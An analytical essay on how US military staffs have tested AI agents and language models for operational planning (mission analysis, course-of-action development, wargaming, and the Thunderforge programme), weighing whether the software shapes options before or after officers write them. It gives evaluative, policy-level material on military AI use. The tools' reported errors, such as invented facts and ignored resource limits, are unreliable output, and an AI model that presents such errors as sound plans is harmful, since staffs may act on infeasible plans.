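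The pair divided the work among four agents. One read all the scenario documents and listed the tasks, constraints, assumptions and shortages. Another read only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and described the terrain and the enemy. A third merged their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating courses of action. The last agent turned all this into briefing slides without access to the original documents, so it could not detect a task that an earlier agent had missed.

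Weist and Kepley report that the fourteen students took about 5 hours, although the parts they list (4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour making slides and half an hour rehearsing) add up to 5.5. The pair with the agents took 2 hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The gap is much wider in person-hours, at roughly 70 against 4. However, the 2 hours include no rehearsal and no separate time for checking the output, a step Weist and Kepley consider essential.

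Weist and Kepley compared the two briefings on a scale where 100% meant an exact match with the students' products. The agents' briefing scored 60% overall, and 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. Its intelligence section scored only 30%, because the agent could describe obstacles and enemy positions in words but could not draw them. The briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley attribute these omissions to gaps in the instructions.

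This scale measures how closely the agents' work matched the students', not how good it was. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students', but any such improvement makes the match less exact. An agent that reproduced a student's mistake would not lower its score. Weist and Kepley don't identify the judges or say whether the judges knew which team had produced which briefing, and judges who knew could easily have favoured one side. The 90% figure also leaves out the work the agents did worst, including mapping, and a brigade needs a map of the banks to cross a river.

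The experiment used one team on each side and one scenario, so it can't separate the effect of the agents from the abilities of the people. The time saving is the most convincing result because it is too large for a dispute over scoring to remove. The claim that an agent can fill in for missing intelligence specialists is much less convincing, though Weist and Kepley regard it as confirmed. It rests on the lowest-scoring section, and a staff without an intelligence officer would struggle to spot errors in an intelligence estimate.

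The evaluation criteria that the agents propose would also influence planning after mission analysis. Suppose an agent proposes speed, simplicity and low casualties as the criteria for the river crossing. A slow plan built around deception will probably lose when the staff compares its options, even if officers wrote every option themselves. Officers who know the criteria in advance may not write such a plan at all. A commander can avoid this by setting the criteria personally, or by asking the staff for its own list before anyone sees the agent's.

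Neither team wrote any courses of action, because the experiment ended with mission analysis. (*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, in Small Wars Journal, describes a separate exercise at the college in which students spent three days developing options before an agent played them out.) The fourteen students did define the problem without relying on the agents' analysis, so the two analyses would have been useful checks on each other. If one team had found a constraint that the other had missed, the staff would have known where to look again. Weist and Kepley say that the AI revealed hidden assumptions, but they give no example and describe no meeting at which the teams compared their findings.

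They address the objection that a fluent, orderly product can hide trade-offs that a staff would have uncovered by arguing. They answer that people must validate the output, and that officers freed from routine synthesis can put more effort into framing the problem. This is plausible if the headquarters keeps all fourteen officers and has them challenge the agents' draft. But the labour saving makes it tempting to hand mission analysis to two officers and send the other twelve elsewhere, which would leave far less argument.

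### Consultation at will

Giving planners a question-and-answer tool is simpler than running a second team, and Marine officers tried it early. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, an experimental model that volunteers from Scale AI adapted for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Jensen taught at the school and Tadross worked for Scale AI, so both had an interest in the outcome. The students were planning military activities across a region to deter an adversary without fighting. Scale AI's team loaded Hermes with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, and taught the students how to question it. During the exercise, the team logged the students' questions and talked to them informally.

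Many of the students' questions were requests for information about trade links, elections, Chinese infrastructure investments and how a particular country uses its diesel submarines. Students also used Hermes to generate hypotheses about when and where their side might gain an advantage, which comes closer to asking for part of an option. Jensen and Tadross write that the model helped planners "refine their courses of action". This suggests the students already had some options in mind, but Jensen and Tadross don't say whether anyone had written them down before using Hermes. They give no counts and had no comparison group, so the pilot mainly shows what planners chose to ask.

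In the Marine Corps Command and Staff College exercises, language model use fell after mission analysis. Chapa and Cantu explain this by distinguishing divergent thinking, which produces new ideas, from convergent thinking, which sorts them into coherent groups. They accept that both occur throughout planning, but they think divergent thinking is easiest to see in mission analysis and that a language model's value is most obvious there.

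One problem with this explanation is that writing several distinguishable courses of action (COAs) also takes divergent thinking. If students had turned to the tool whenever they needed new ideas, its use should have stayed high during COA development. Chapa and Cantu's other observations suggest simpler reasons for the fall in use. Most participants had little experience with such tools and struggled to get anything useful from them, and their enthusiasm soon turned to frustration. That frustration, the redundant output that specialists reported, and the habit of asking colleagues could each have reduced use without any change in the kind of thinking the work required.

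The data don't show which reason mattered most. The surveys record what students thought of the answers, which may differ from how those answers affected the plan. The vendor's logs record how much students used the tool, but not why they stopped. Chapa and Cantu publish no figures from either source, so readers can't tell how steeply use fell or how many students account for the drop. Most use came during mission analysis, so much of it probably happened before the teams had written any options.

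*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), from the US Army War College, describes a game in which one team asked an AI tool directly for a plan. The game took place on 18 July 2025 during a course for officers of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army forces across a region. The team had Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. When they allowed it, still early in the game, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions.

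Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored the limits on the team's resources. The players took thirty minutes to realise this, and even then one deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the plan had anchored the team, meaning its members stayed close to the first proposal they saw. They say the team nearly lost the game because it took so long to correct the plan.

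Although the organisers initially withheld the tool, the team in effect worked machine-first. Wilcox and Metcalf don't mention the players recording a plan before they consulted Donovan, and a delay doesn't guarantee one, because people can spend it discussing the scenario or waiting for the tool. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to spend time thinking about a problem before taking it to a machine. Requiring them to sketch a plan first would be easier to enforce. It might also have helped this team, because a plan based on its actual resources would have made the gap in Donovan's plan more obvious.

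Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They don't describe a team that played the same game without Donovan, and teams without software also become attached to bad plans. The observers already had reasons to expect trouble, which may have affected what they noticed. The players found the fault themselves, so they hadn't stopped checking altogether.

*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long game in May 2025 in which planners used Donovan. When they asked for a figure such as a movement time, the tool estimated it from its data instead of calculating it. It also reasoned poorly about geography and lost earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. A tool with these weaknesses can easily propose a plan that fails the feasibility test. The licence contract didn't allow the government to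 fund improvements, so Donovan stayed as it was. Later models and tools that can run calculations may not share these faults.

A second War College exercise, held on 1 July 2025, complicates the account of anchoring. Students on a course for Army strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation, so in this case they did not anchor on its suggestion. Wilcox and Metcalf don't say whether the students had written down a position before they saw Donovan's.

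Throughout the exercise, neither the students nor the tool mentioned Taiwan, an omission the lead facilitator noticed. The tool was probably following the material in front of it, since neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned the island. Wilcox and Metcalf instead attribute the tool's omission to an inability to reason about situations without precedent, but people have written a great deal about Taiwan, and a direct question about regional consequences might well have brought it up. In consultation at will particularly, planners who frame their questions in the group's terms may get answers that leave out the same things.

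Planners turn to a machine early partly because they are short of people. In Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the War College quote a division operations officer who said that, with limited staff or experience, it is often easier "to edit than create". Barry and Wilcox concede that editing a 70% complete plan may take some creativity, but they expect officers under the strain of combat to accept what the machine gives them.

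They therefore suggest keeping purely generative COA tools away from planning and sustainment teams, and giving those teams software that calculates reliably. For example, a talented planner would take several hours to work out the time, fuel and ammunition an infantry brigade needs to get from an airfield to its objective and set up a defence. A program that did this in seconds would leave the choice of route and method to the planner. The order of work matters less with such a tool, because it supplies quantities, not ideas for a plan.

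Students at the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, which teaches more junior officers, built tools of roughly this kind in the 2026 academic year. Aich explains in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that they learned the planning process without AI before taking an elective in which they made their own software. Of the 23 volunteers, 13 finished, and the school judged ten of their tools good enough for planning exercises. One tool cut the time to draw command-and-control diagrams from hours to 20–30 minutes. Teams that previously had time to present only one command arrangement could now prepare and compare several complete ones.

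Here a tool led people to consider more alternatives by making each one easier to draw. The alternatives concerned who commands whom, which is one part of a course of action. Aich doesn't say how much they differed, or whether the students had thought of each one before using the tool.

She also observed that students who understood planning well quickly caught invented facts and weak assumptions, while weaker planners often missed serious flaws in polished output. This supports teaching people to plan by hand first. But even a trained planner has no independent option for today's mission unless they write one, so the training does more to keep them from accepting a bad plan than to keep them from starting with the machine's plan.

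### Fixed checkpoints

Chapa and Cantu propose checkpoints that would make the tool part of the procedure instead of leaving its use to habit. Team leaders would prepare draft prompts in advance, and members would use them to evaluate their own work against the machine's.

For a river crossing, this could mean that the engineer and logistics officers first list what limits the crossing, then run a prepared prompt to get the tool's list from the same order. They would have to explain each difference. The tool's list might omit a weak approach road, or the officers might have forgotten that the bridge sets must be returned by a certain date. At COA comparison, the staff would score its options before seeing the tool's scores.

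The comparison is an independent check only if the officers finish their lists first, which Chapa and Cantu do not require. Their suggested checkpoints also leave out COA development, so a team could follow the scheme and still take its first option from a chatbot between checkpoints. They recommend the scheme but have not reported a trial of it.

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an intelligence exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a staff group with no intelligence officer used Anthropic's Claude to help judge which of five enemy courses of action was under way. The students gave Claude each new piece of scripted information as it arrived, and Claude wrote a report on what the information implied. About every ten turns, it also produced a tracker with recommendations, which the students discussed and challenged.

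After 40 pieces of information, Claude put the probability of one enemy plan at 60–65% and of another at 30–35%. The students gave more weight than Claude did to heavy bridging equipment on one of the enemy's routes. They let Claude's assessment continue as a contrary view instead of correcting it immediately, to see which judgement later information would support.

Keeping both judgements is a sensible use of checkpoints, because an early correction would have removed the disagreement. The students' view wasn't independent, though, since they read Claude's reports after every turn. Noll and McConnell don't report which enemy plan was the real one, so the bridging dispute remains unresolved. The exercise supplied all five options, so nobody wrote any before or after consulting the tool.

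The Army's 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, has gone further and used AI at set steps in a demanding field exercise, but kept it out of COA development. The exercise was an April 2026 rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where units fight a live opposing force. Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, report in an account for the Modern War Institute that the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which they consider much faster than most brigades.

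When an order arrived from division, an AI tool extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines. Another tool drafted a structured mission analysis, which officers then checked. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer developed the course-of-action concepts themselves at the map, without asking the AI for any.

The planners next used AI to write up their decisions. In one case the lead plans officer talked through a defensive plan for twenty minutes, with the intelligence and fire support officers adding details, while a transcription tool recorded them. Thirty minutes later a language model had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. The executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff's synchronisation meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

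So this staff wrote its own options before a machine worked on them, but it had already used a machine during mission analysis. The captains say a staff with a structured draft behaves very differently under a deadline from one starting from empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, but it also implies that the draft affects how officers see the problem. Whether the draft narrowed their options depends on whether it named a means the division's order had left open.

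The drafts contained serious errors. The captains list wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that mark stages of an advance), invented names for control measures, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as checked. One advantage of having people devise the options is that they can more easily catch errors in the write-up.

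The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that using AI for mission analysis and orders had given the staff more time for wargaming, a step that Harrell found division staffs often skip. Bell also said that battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead, leaving time to rehearse and to build a defence that held. These accounts come from people who ran the experiment, and no comparable brigade planned the same fight without the tools. They show that this division of work is practical at a brigade's pace, but not how varied the staff's hand-made options were.

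Bell and his captains give different reasons for keeping AI out of COA development. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Bell says that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that the work needs a skilled staff. The captains argue that developing options means deciding where to concentrate force and what risk to accept, decisions they say belong to the commander and staff however good the software becomes. A model that could read terrain reliably would therefore give the brigade reason to reconsider its practice on Bell's argument, but not on the captains'.

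## Tools that test the staff's options afterwards

The officers of the 3rd Mobile Brigade wrote their courses of action by hand and then used software to write up and question them. Tools meant for this order of work do one or more of three things: fill in the details of an option that people have sketched, play it out against an opponent, or list its weaknesses. The US Army was experimenting with the first two in 2000, long before language models could draft a plan.

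### Filling in a human sketch

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) explains how the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) turned the sketch and written statement that normally describe an option into a detailed timetable for a brigade or division. The planner entered the units, boundaries and usable routes, along with 2 to 20 main activities, such as one battalion seizing a hill and another attacking an enemy company. The planner could also enter the enemy's likely moves and set the order of events.

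CADET used rules drawn from military experts to break each activity into smaller ones. It worked in batches of 10 to 20, assigning units, choosing routes and estimating time, losses and supplies for each batch before starting the next. It produced a schedule of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

CADET also ran a short wargame while it built the plan. If the sketch had one unit advance through another's lines, the program looked for enemy artillery within range and added an enemy bombardment. It then tasked friendly units with finding the guns and firing back. It stopped after one action, one reaction and one counteraction, and did not compare alternative enemy reactions. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that if an intelligent enemy would never choose the reaction CADET had picked, a large part of the plan could be wrong.

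The strategy came from the human sketch. Kott and colleagues rejected game-theory methods, which calculate a strategy, partly because the finished plan had to follow the user's own. When a plan broke a constraint, for example because a unit would arrive late, CADET completed it anyway and highlighted the problem. The developers had found that officers could often work around such a problem or were willing to accept the risk. In other cases, the problem meant the sketch needed changing.

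Kott and colleagues compared CADET with people on five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, for which they had the original sketches and the synchronisation matrices that staffs had written by hand. CADET produced its own matrix from each sketch, and a retired officer then changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries. Nine officers, most of them still serving, graded the matrices without knowing who or what had produced them. Each matrix also appeared in a disguised version, with human work tidied to look like computer output and spelling mistakes added to CADET's.

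On a ten-point scale where 5 meant typical Army quality, CADET's matrices averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4. Each matrix took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and about 16 for the staffs. The 16 hours is an estimate from people familiar with similar exercises, and the 0.4 leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch, but neither problem is large enough to close the gap. The finding of equal quality is less certain. Each officer graded four packages, for about 18 gradings on each side, and the grades had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of a full point. The staffs and CADET also worked from the same sketches, so the grades can't be used to judge which would produce better or more varied ideas.

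In an earlier experiment, officers did write the options. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes eight officers at Fort Leavenworth working in two groups of four, though Kott and colleagues later give the number as eight in each team. One group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used a set of tools that included CADET, and the next day they swapped methods. Each group had to produce three sketches with statements, and a full matrix for the option it thought best.

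Officers using the tools changed only 10–15% of the entries in the generated matrix, which Rasch and colleagues interpret as agreement with the rest. But they also had trouble understanding the matrix, which was unusually long and detailed, and people also leave entries alone when they can't follow them. Rasch and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but badly for presenting someone else's. If so, an officer who has not worked out the timetable would have trouble finding a mistake in it.

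Rasch and colleagues found no evidence that the tools led to less imaginative plans. Their explanation, that the officers could draw whatever they liked, is reasonable, but they describe no measure of imagination and claim no statistical relevance for their results. They also suggest that faster analysis would let staffs explore more options, including unconventional ones. Their experiment couldn't test this because both groups had to produce exactly three options.

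### Playing the option out

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids for a more ambitious system called Deep Green. Commanders and their staffs would draw and describe options, and software would combine them with the enemy's options to simulate many possible futures. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, the programme manager, Colonel John Surdu, contrasts this approach with research on computers that generate options for people to choose from. The goal was to analyse and present three options for each side in under 30 minutes in the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third.

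Deep Green was also meant to keep working during the battle. A component called Crystal Ball would use incoming reports to update the likelihood of each possible future, discard those that had become very unlikely, and prompt the commander for new options where a likely future had none. People would still write the options, but the software would influence which situations they wrote them for.

DARPA explained this arrangement in its solicitation, which Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes as stating that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". DARPA still planned to add some later, beginning with "clever mutations" of the human ones, so any further round of planning would have started with the machine's options.

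*A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, describes how one contractor, SAIC, designed the simulation. The simulation began with the commander's plan as a single line of tasks and added branches where events might diverge, such as at a road junction or on contact with the enemy. At each branching point, the system could use rules to ignore the alternatives, stop following a branch or choose how much detail to simulate. It would also remove "blind alleys", sequences of tasks from which the force could no longer reach its goal.

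Discarding branches saves computing time, but it lets programmers' rules determine which futures an officer sees. For example, a river crossing might succeed only if the enemy left the northern ford unguarded. If the rules discarded that possibility as too unlikely to simulate, an officer with good reason to expect it might never see the crossing succeed. The design creates this risk, but Pratt and colleagues report no trial in which it happened.

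Language models have made a simpler form of this testing possible in a classroom. Two groups of 16 students at the Command and General Staff College spent three days developing options for a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific, then wargamed those options with an AI agent on 12 November 2025. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, an instructor, and five colleagues describe the exercise in Small Wars Journal.

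Their agent ran on the Army's Vantage platform and had the full scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile effectiveness. Because language models handle geography poorly, the staff laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map. Students entered each action in a spreadsheet, using a fixed format for its phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. They had two hours of training in how to instruct the agent and when to override it.

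In each turn the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, with tables of losses, new positions and remaining supplies. The officers discussed this for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected it if necessary and entered the next moves. Reading 1,200 words takes most people four or five minutes, so such a short discussion can catch an implausible loss figure but probably not an error in the reasoning.

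The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two. If nine is the combined total, as Williams and colleagues imply, each group averaged four or five, which is still a large gain. They also equate the nine turns with 900 because the agent ran hundreds of random variations of each. That exaggerates the benefit, because repeating one move with different luck gives a better estimate of its result but doesn't test other moves.

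On the sixth turn, the agent identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supply had missed. Students also used its output to improve how allied forces coordinated their fire. They corrected the agent too, making enemy missiles more lethal when it underestimated a salvo and stopping supply sites from moving without orders. Williams and colleagues report 40% more risks and branches than in the groups without AI, though playing more turns would probably account for some of the increase.

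These changes improved existing plans. Williams and colleagues report no case in which a group abandoned an option or wrote a new one, and they don't explain how the students dealt with the fuel shortage. But the agent's analysis did contribute to weighted scores for each option, such as 8 out of 10 for tempo and 7 for sustainability, which informed the commander's decision.

Another wargame at the college showed how easily such results can shift with the amount of detail the agent is given. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by Weist, Kepley and a second student, Major Braxton Musgrove, describes a test of two options. For the first, the staff gave the agent a detailed account of every friendly action, and the results repeatedly favoured friendly forces. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, one with the same detailed format and one with only the main effort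 and key tasks. The agent with the shorter description gave results the staff considered far more realistic.

The wording of a plan can change the outcome of its test. A staff that describes its favourite option at length and the alternative in two sentences may unintentionally give the favourite an advantage. Using the same format for both would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't show which format gives the right answer, since the only standard in this test was the staff's sense of realism.

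The staff's sense of what was realistic could also be wrong. In one turn, three friendly companies held down more than five enemy companies and kept 75% of their combat power, while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the agent cited the available air and artillery support, which the officers had unconsciously assumed would have little effect. They reran the turn with both kinds of support weakened, and the friendly companies kept 55%.

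Weist and colleagues conclude that the rerun proved the agent's logic sound. The rerun showed that the agent took air and artillery support into account, but not that 75% was a good estimate. Testing that estimate would have required comparing it with real battles or an established combat model. The exchange was still useful because it exposed an assumption that the officers hadn't known they were making.

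*GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes how the laboratory connected language models to AFSIM, a simulation that the US military already uses to model weapons and battles. Users describe in ordinary language what they want to try, and the simulation calculates the results from physics. This should give estimates of losses a firmer basis than a language model's reading of tables, although the language model can still misunderstand the plan when passing it to the simulation.

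GenWar would mainly help a staff by letting it test many variants. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) explains that GenWar's developers want to automate much of the work of designing, setting up and running a wargame. Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) reports that players in APL's GenWar Lab, due to open in 2026, could quickly try different strategies, with AI agents acting as staff advisers or enemy leaders.

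A staff planning a river crossing might simulate it at midnight and at dawn, with two bridge sets and with three, and against a cautious enemy and an aggressive one. The staff would learn a good deal about its plan, but every run would be a version of the same crossing. GenWar would be machine-after if the staff brought the plan, but machine-first if a player asked an AI adviser for a strategy and then simulated it.

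### The cost of another screen

The best-controlled recent experiment on course-of-action (COA) analysis found no benefit from the software. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant built by the simulation company CAE, with a collaborator from Dstl, Britain's defence science laboratory. Ten CAE employees with no military experience protected a simulated site by sending a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to investigate and deal with intruders, attacks, hazards and false alarms.

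Each person did the task four times, with and without the assistant at each of two difficulty levels. The easier version had five threats one after another in ten minutes, and the harder one had fourteen that could overlap. Price and colleagues recorded how many threats people investigated and resolved, how fast they responded and where they looked. Participants also rated their workload, the system's usability and their trust in the assistant.

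In the harder version, participants investigated 84% of threats without the assistant and 67% with it, a difference of about two threats out of fourteen. They resolved about 42% without it and 41% with it. The assistant did not significantly improve response times either. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at it, which left less time to watch the simulation. Price and colleagues attribute the missed investigations to this distraction, which fits the eye-tracking data.

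Although its makers call it an analysis assistant, one of its models drafted a complete plan at the start, before participants had made one. Participants never saw this plan, but a second model turned it into suggestions for the next step. They could easily read a suggestion before deciding what to do, so the study provides little evidence about testing a staff's own options. It does show that reading a machine's advice takes attention away from other tasks. However, a brigade staff around a map has more time than someone with fourteen alarms to answer, and trained officers might have ignored poor suggestions more quickly.

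The assistant's answers also show why a staff has to check a machine's tests. The researchers thought most of its suggestions seemed credible, but when one user asked for more armed units, it said they were available when there was only one. In a wargame, an error like that could make an impossible plan look feasible.

### Listing weaknesses

Software can also criticise a plan without simulating it. The captains of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, writing for Modern War Institute, call their executive officer's machine-generated questions their most underappreciated use of AI. One question was about the brigade's greatest vulnerability while a unit passed through another's lines. Thunderforge's critic agents are also meant to find weaknesses in plans.

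When a tool raises a weakness as a question, the staff still decide whether it matters and what to do about it. Scoring the options encourages them to drop the lowest-scoring one, and proposing a replacement plan gives them a machine-generated starting point for the next round. Questions interfere least with the staff's own ideas, but they also help least, since an officer who has missed a fuel shortage may answer a question about fuel with the same wrong figure that led to the oversight.

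### Which options survive

Staff wrote the first options themselves in all three cases. CADET was designed to work that way, and the staff-college wargame of November 2025 and the 3rd Mobile Brigade did it by procedure. None of these cases included a measure of how much the options differed, so the claim that they were more varied than options written after reading a machine's is an inference. A staff working without a machine can still write one real plan and two fillers.

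A tool that tests the staff's options may influence which ones reach the commander. Its analysis has contributed to the scores that a commander received, and a plan's wording has changed its test result. Nobody has yet reported a staff dropping a sound option because of a machine's score, but this would be hard to notice because the rejected plan would never be carried out.

Plans that the tool represents poorly are probably most at risk. CADET could expand only the kinds of activity in its rules, and the staff-college agent calculated losses from tables of missile effectiveness. A feint at the southern ford works by changing what the enemy commander believes, so a tool that mainly counts losses and fuel would record what the feint used up but might miss its benefit. CADET's developers partly dealt with this by showing officers a flawed plan in full and letting them keep it. A ranked list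 gives officers less reason to look at the plan in last place.

Criticism may also come too late for the staff to start again. The students had spent three days on their options before the agent tested them, and the wargame led to adjustments. Lateness is an inferred explanation, since the plans may have needed only adjustments. But Kott and colleagues found that faults in the detailed plan could often be traced to the sketch, and the officers in the earlier experiment wanted changes in the matrix to update the sketch and statement automatically. Without that link, the staff can adjust the timetable more easily than they can reconsider the crossing.

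Faster tools could solve this by testing rough sketches on the first day, when abandoning one means losing an hour's work. But officers would then see the results while still writing options, and those results would influence the options they wrote later. A staff could limit this by sketching all its options before testing any of them.

Over months, planners may learn to write what the tool scores well. This too is an inference, because none of these experiments followed a staff long enough to see it. Some officers Kott and colleagues interviewed worried that computer-assisted plans would be predictable to the enemy. People also seem to learn quickly how to get what they want from such systems. Users in the CAE study could get the assistant to reveal future threats, and the staff-college officers soon learned which style of description produced results they found believable.

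The planners' incentive depends on how the tool scores their options. COA-GPT's test awarded points for each unit that advanced over a bridge, so planners who trained against that score would have a reason to send everything across and none to hold a force back as a threat. They would still write every option themselves, but their options could become more alike with each exercise. A headquarters could check for this by having officers wargame some options by hand and comparing which ones survive with the tool's results.

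## Thunderforge: one programme that works at several steps

Thunderforge is a US military programme to build AI agents that help large headquarters plan campaigns. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, runs it, and the company Scale AI leads development. The programme covers most of the planning process, from reading source documents to writing orders, so the software may act before the planners at one step and after them at another. The order is least clear when the staff develops courses of action.

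### From solicitation to exercise

DIU invited proposals in 2024. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* quotes the solicitation. In it, DIU described staffs that had to combine information from many sources, consider several courses of action and write detailed plans and orders, often with little time. DIU wanted to speed up this work "while maintaining rigor and human judgment".

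On 5 March 2025 DIU announced that it had awarded Scale AI a prototype contract. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) names two main partners. Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril, a defence technology company, is connecting Scale AI's models to its Lattice software for modelling and simulation. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) noted that the announcements did not give the contract's value.

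The first users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters responsible for US forces in those regions. DIU expected them to use the system to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. Perez reports that General Peter Andrysiak, European Command's chief of staff, praised it as crucial to the command's effort to digitise its decision-making. If the prototype worked, DIU planned to extend it to the other combatant commands.

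Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to add Thunderforge to the second part of Pacific Sentry, an annual tabletop exercise in which the headquarters and its subordinate commands face a simulated enemy. The first part took place in early April 2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said the staff was already using a large language model for "courses-of-action assessment". beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces part of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise that June.

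Neither account gives results. Stephenson's word "assessment" suggests that the options existed before the model evaluated them, but he didn't say who wrote them. Pacific Sentry also helps the command's forces get certified as ready for combat, so studying the software's effect on planning was not the organisers' only task.

In January 2026 Scale AI said testing was under way at both commands. In May the Pentagon raised the ceiling of a separate agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). The agreement's stated purpose, to help sift data and assist decisions, was broad, so the ceiling is weak evidence of what Thunderforge costs.

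Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), which the company wrote for European governments in July, calls its planning agents "under development and testing" but also refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands". Both descriptions can be true if the commands are using prototypes. In October, *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reported that the same two commands were using the technology and mentioned no others, so the expansion DIU had hoped for may not have begun.

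### What the software was meant to do

DefenseScoop lists the functions the military wanted. The table below matches each one to a step of the joint planning process and an order of work. These assignments, which DIU did not publish, follow from what the software would need before it could perform each function.

| Function | Planning step | Order of work |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise large volumes of information | Mission analysis | Machine-first only where the summary names a means of accomplishing the mission |
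| Identify insights, patterns and relationships | Mission analysis | As above, though an insight is more likely to suggest a means |
| Draft operations plans, concept plans and orders | Plan or order development | Machine-after if the staff wrote the approved option; machine-first if the draft supplies one |
| Wargame courses of action | COA analysis | Machine-after if the staff wrote the options |
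| Compare advantages, disadvantages and risks | COA comparison | Machine-after if the staff wrote the options |

The second function could influence the staff's options more than its place in mission analysis suggests. Suppose the software reads thousands of reports and finds that an enemy's fuel passes through two ports. A good intelligence officer would want to know this, but it also makes attacking the ports an obvious plan. If the same reports show that the enemy is short of trained pilots and the software omits this, planners may never think of wearing down the enemy's air force instead.

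Once a commander has approved a course of action, a drafting tool that turns it into an order does much the same job as the language model that wrote up the 3rd Mobile Brigade's plans. Without an approved option, the software has to choose one to produce a plan, so an officer who asked only for a first draft would also get a course of action the software had chosen.

DefenseScoop's list does not include generating courses of action. In the solicitation, as quoted there, planners consider courses of action and the software wargames them. According to DIU's announcement of the award, quoted in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Friar and Payne, 2025), the system would also allow planners to "generate multiple courses of action" and then wargame them with AI. In that sentence planners generate the options, which could mean that officers sketch their own more quickly because the software has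 already organised the information, or that they ask the software for three options and receive them.

### Drafting plans or criticising them

Early press coverage described Thunderforge both as a system that writes plans and as one that critiques them. In Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, DIU and Scale AI said that Thunderforge would automate many staff processes, help to draft plans and wargame alternative courses of action. Breaking Defense expected, based on earlier military experiments, that the language models would generate draft planning documents for staff officers to review. The IEEE Spectrum article instead describes agents that critique war plans across military domains and flag weaknesses that human planners overlooked. This implies that people have already written a plan.

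The same article quotes Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, who says that operators will apply their judgement "to the options generated", so both descriptions date from the same stage of the project. A system with many agents can do both jobs if one agent drafts a plan and others criticise it. But the critics would then be catching oversights in the software's plan, and the planners would still have no plan of their own.

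Critics are also less useful if they tend to miss the same things as the drafter. Two agents running on the same language model might both overlook a feint, for example. Scale AI reduces this risk by having its agents draw on a range of models and by checking plans against simulations. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for DIU, told IEEE Spectrum that a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulation that includes a map would expose that error, but it would not reveal that an option such as a blockade had been overlooked.

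By January 2026 Scale AI was putting more emphasis on producing options. In *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), the company says it wants agents to take on planning steps that need more expertise and judgement, such as COA development. It explains that speeding up paperwork is not Thunderforge's main purpose, because language models can already write staff estimates and warning orders. By contrast, the 3rd Mobile Brigade used AI for much of the paperwork and kept COA development for its officers.

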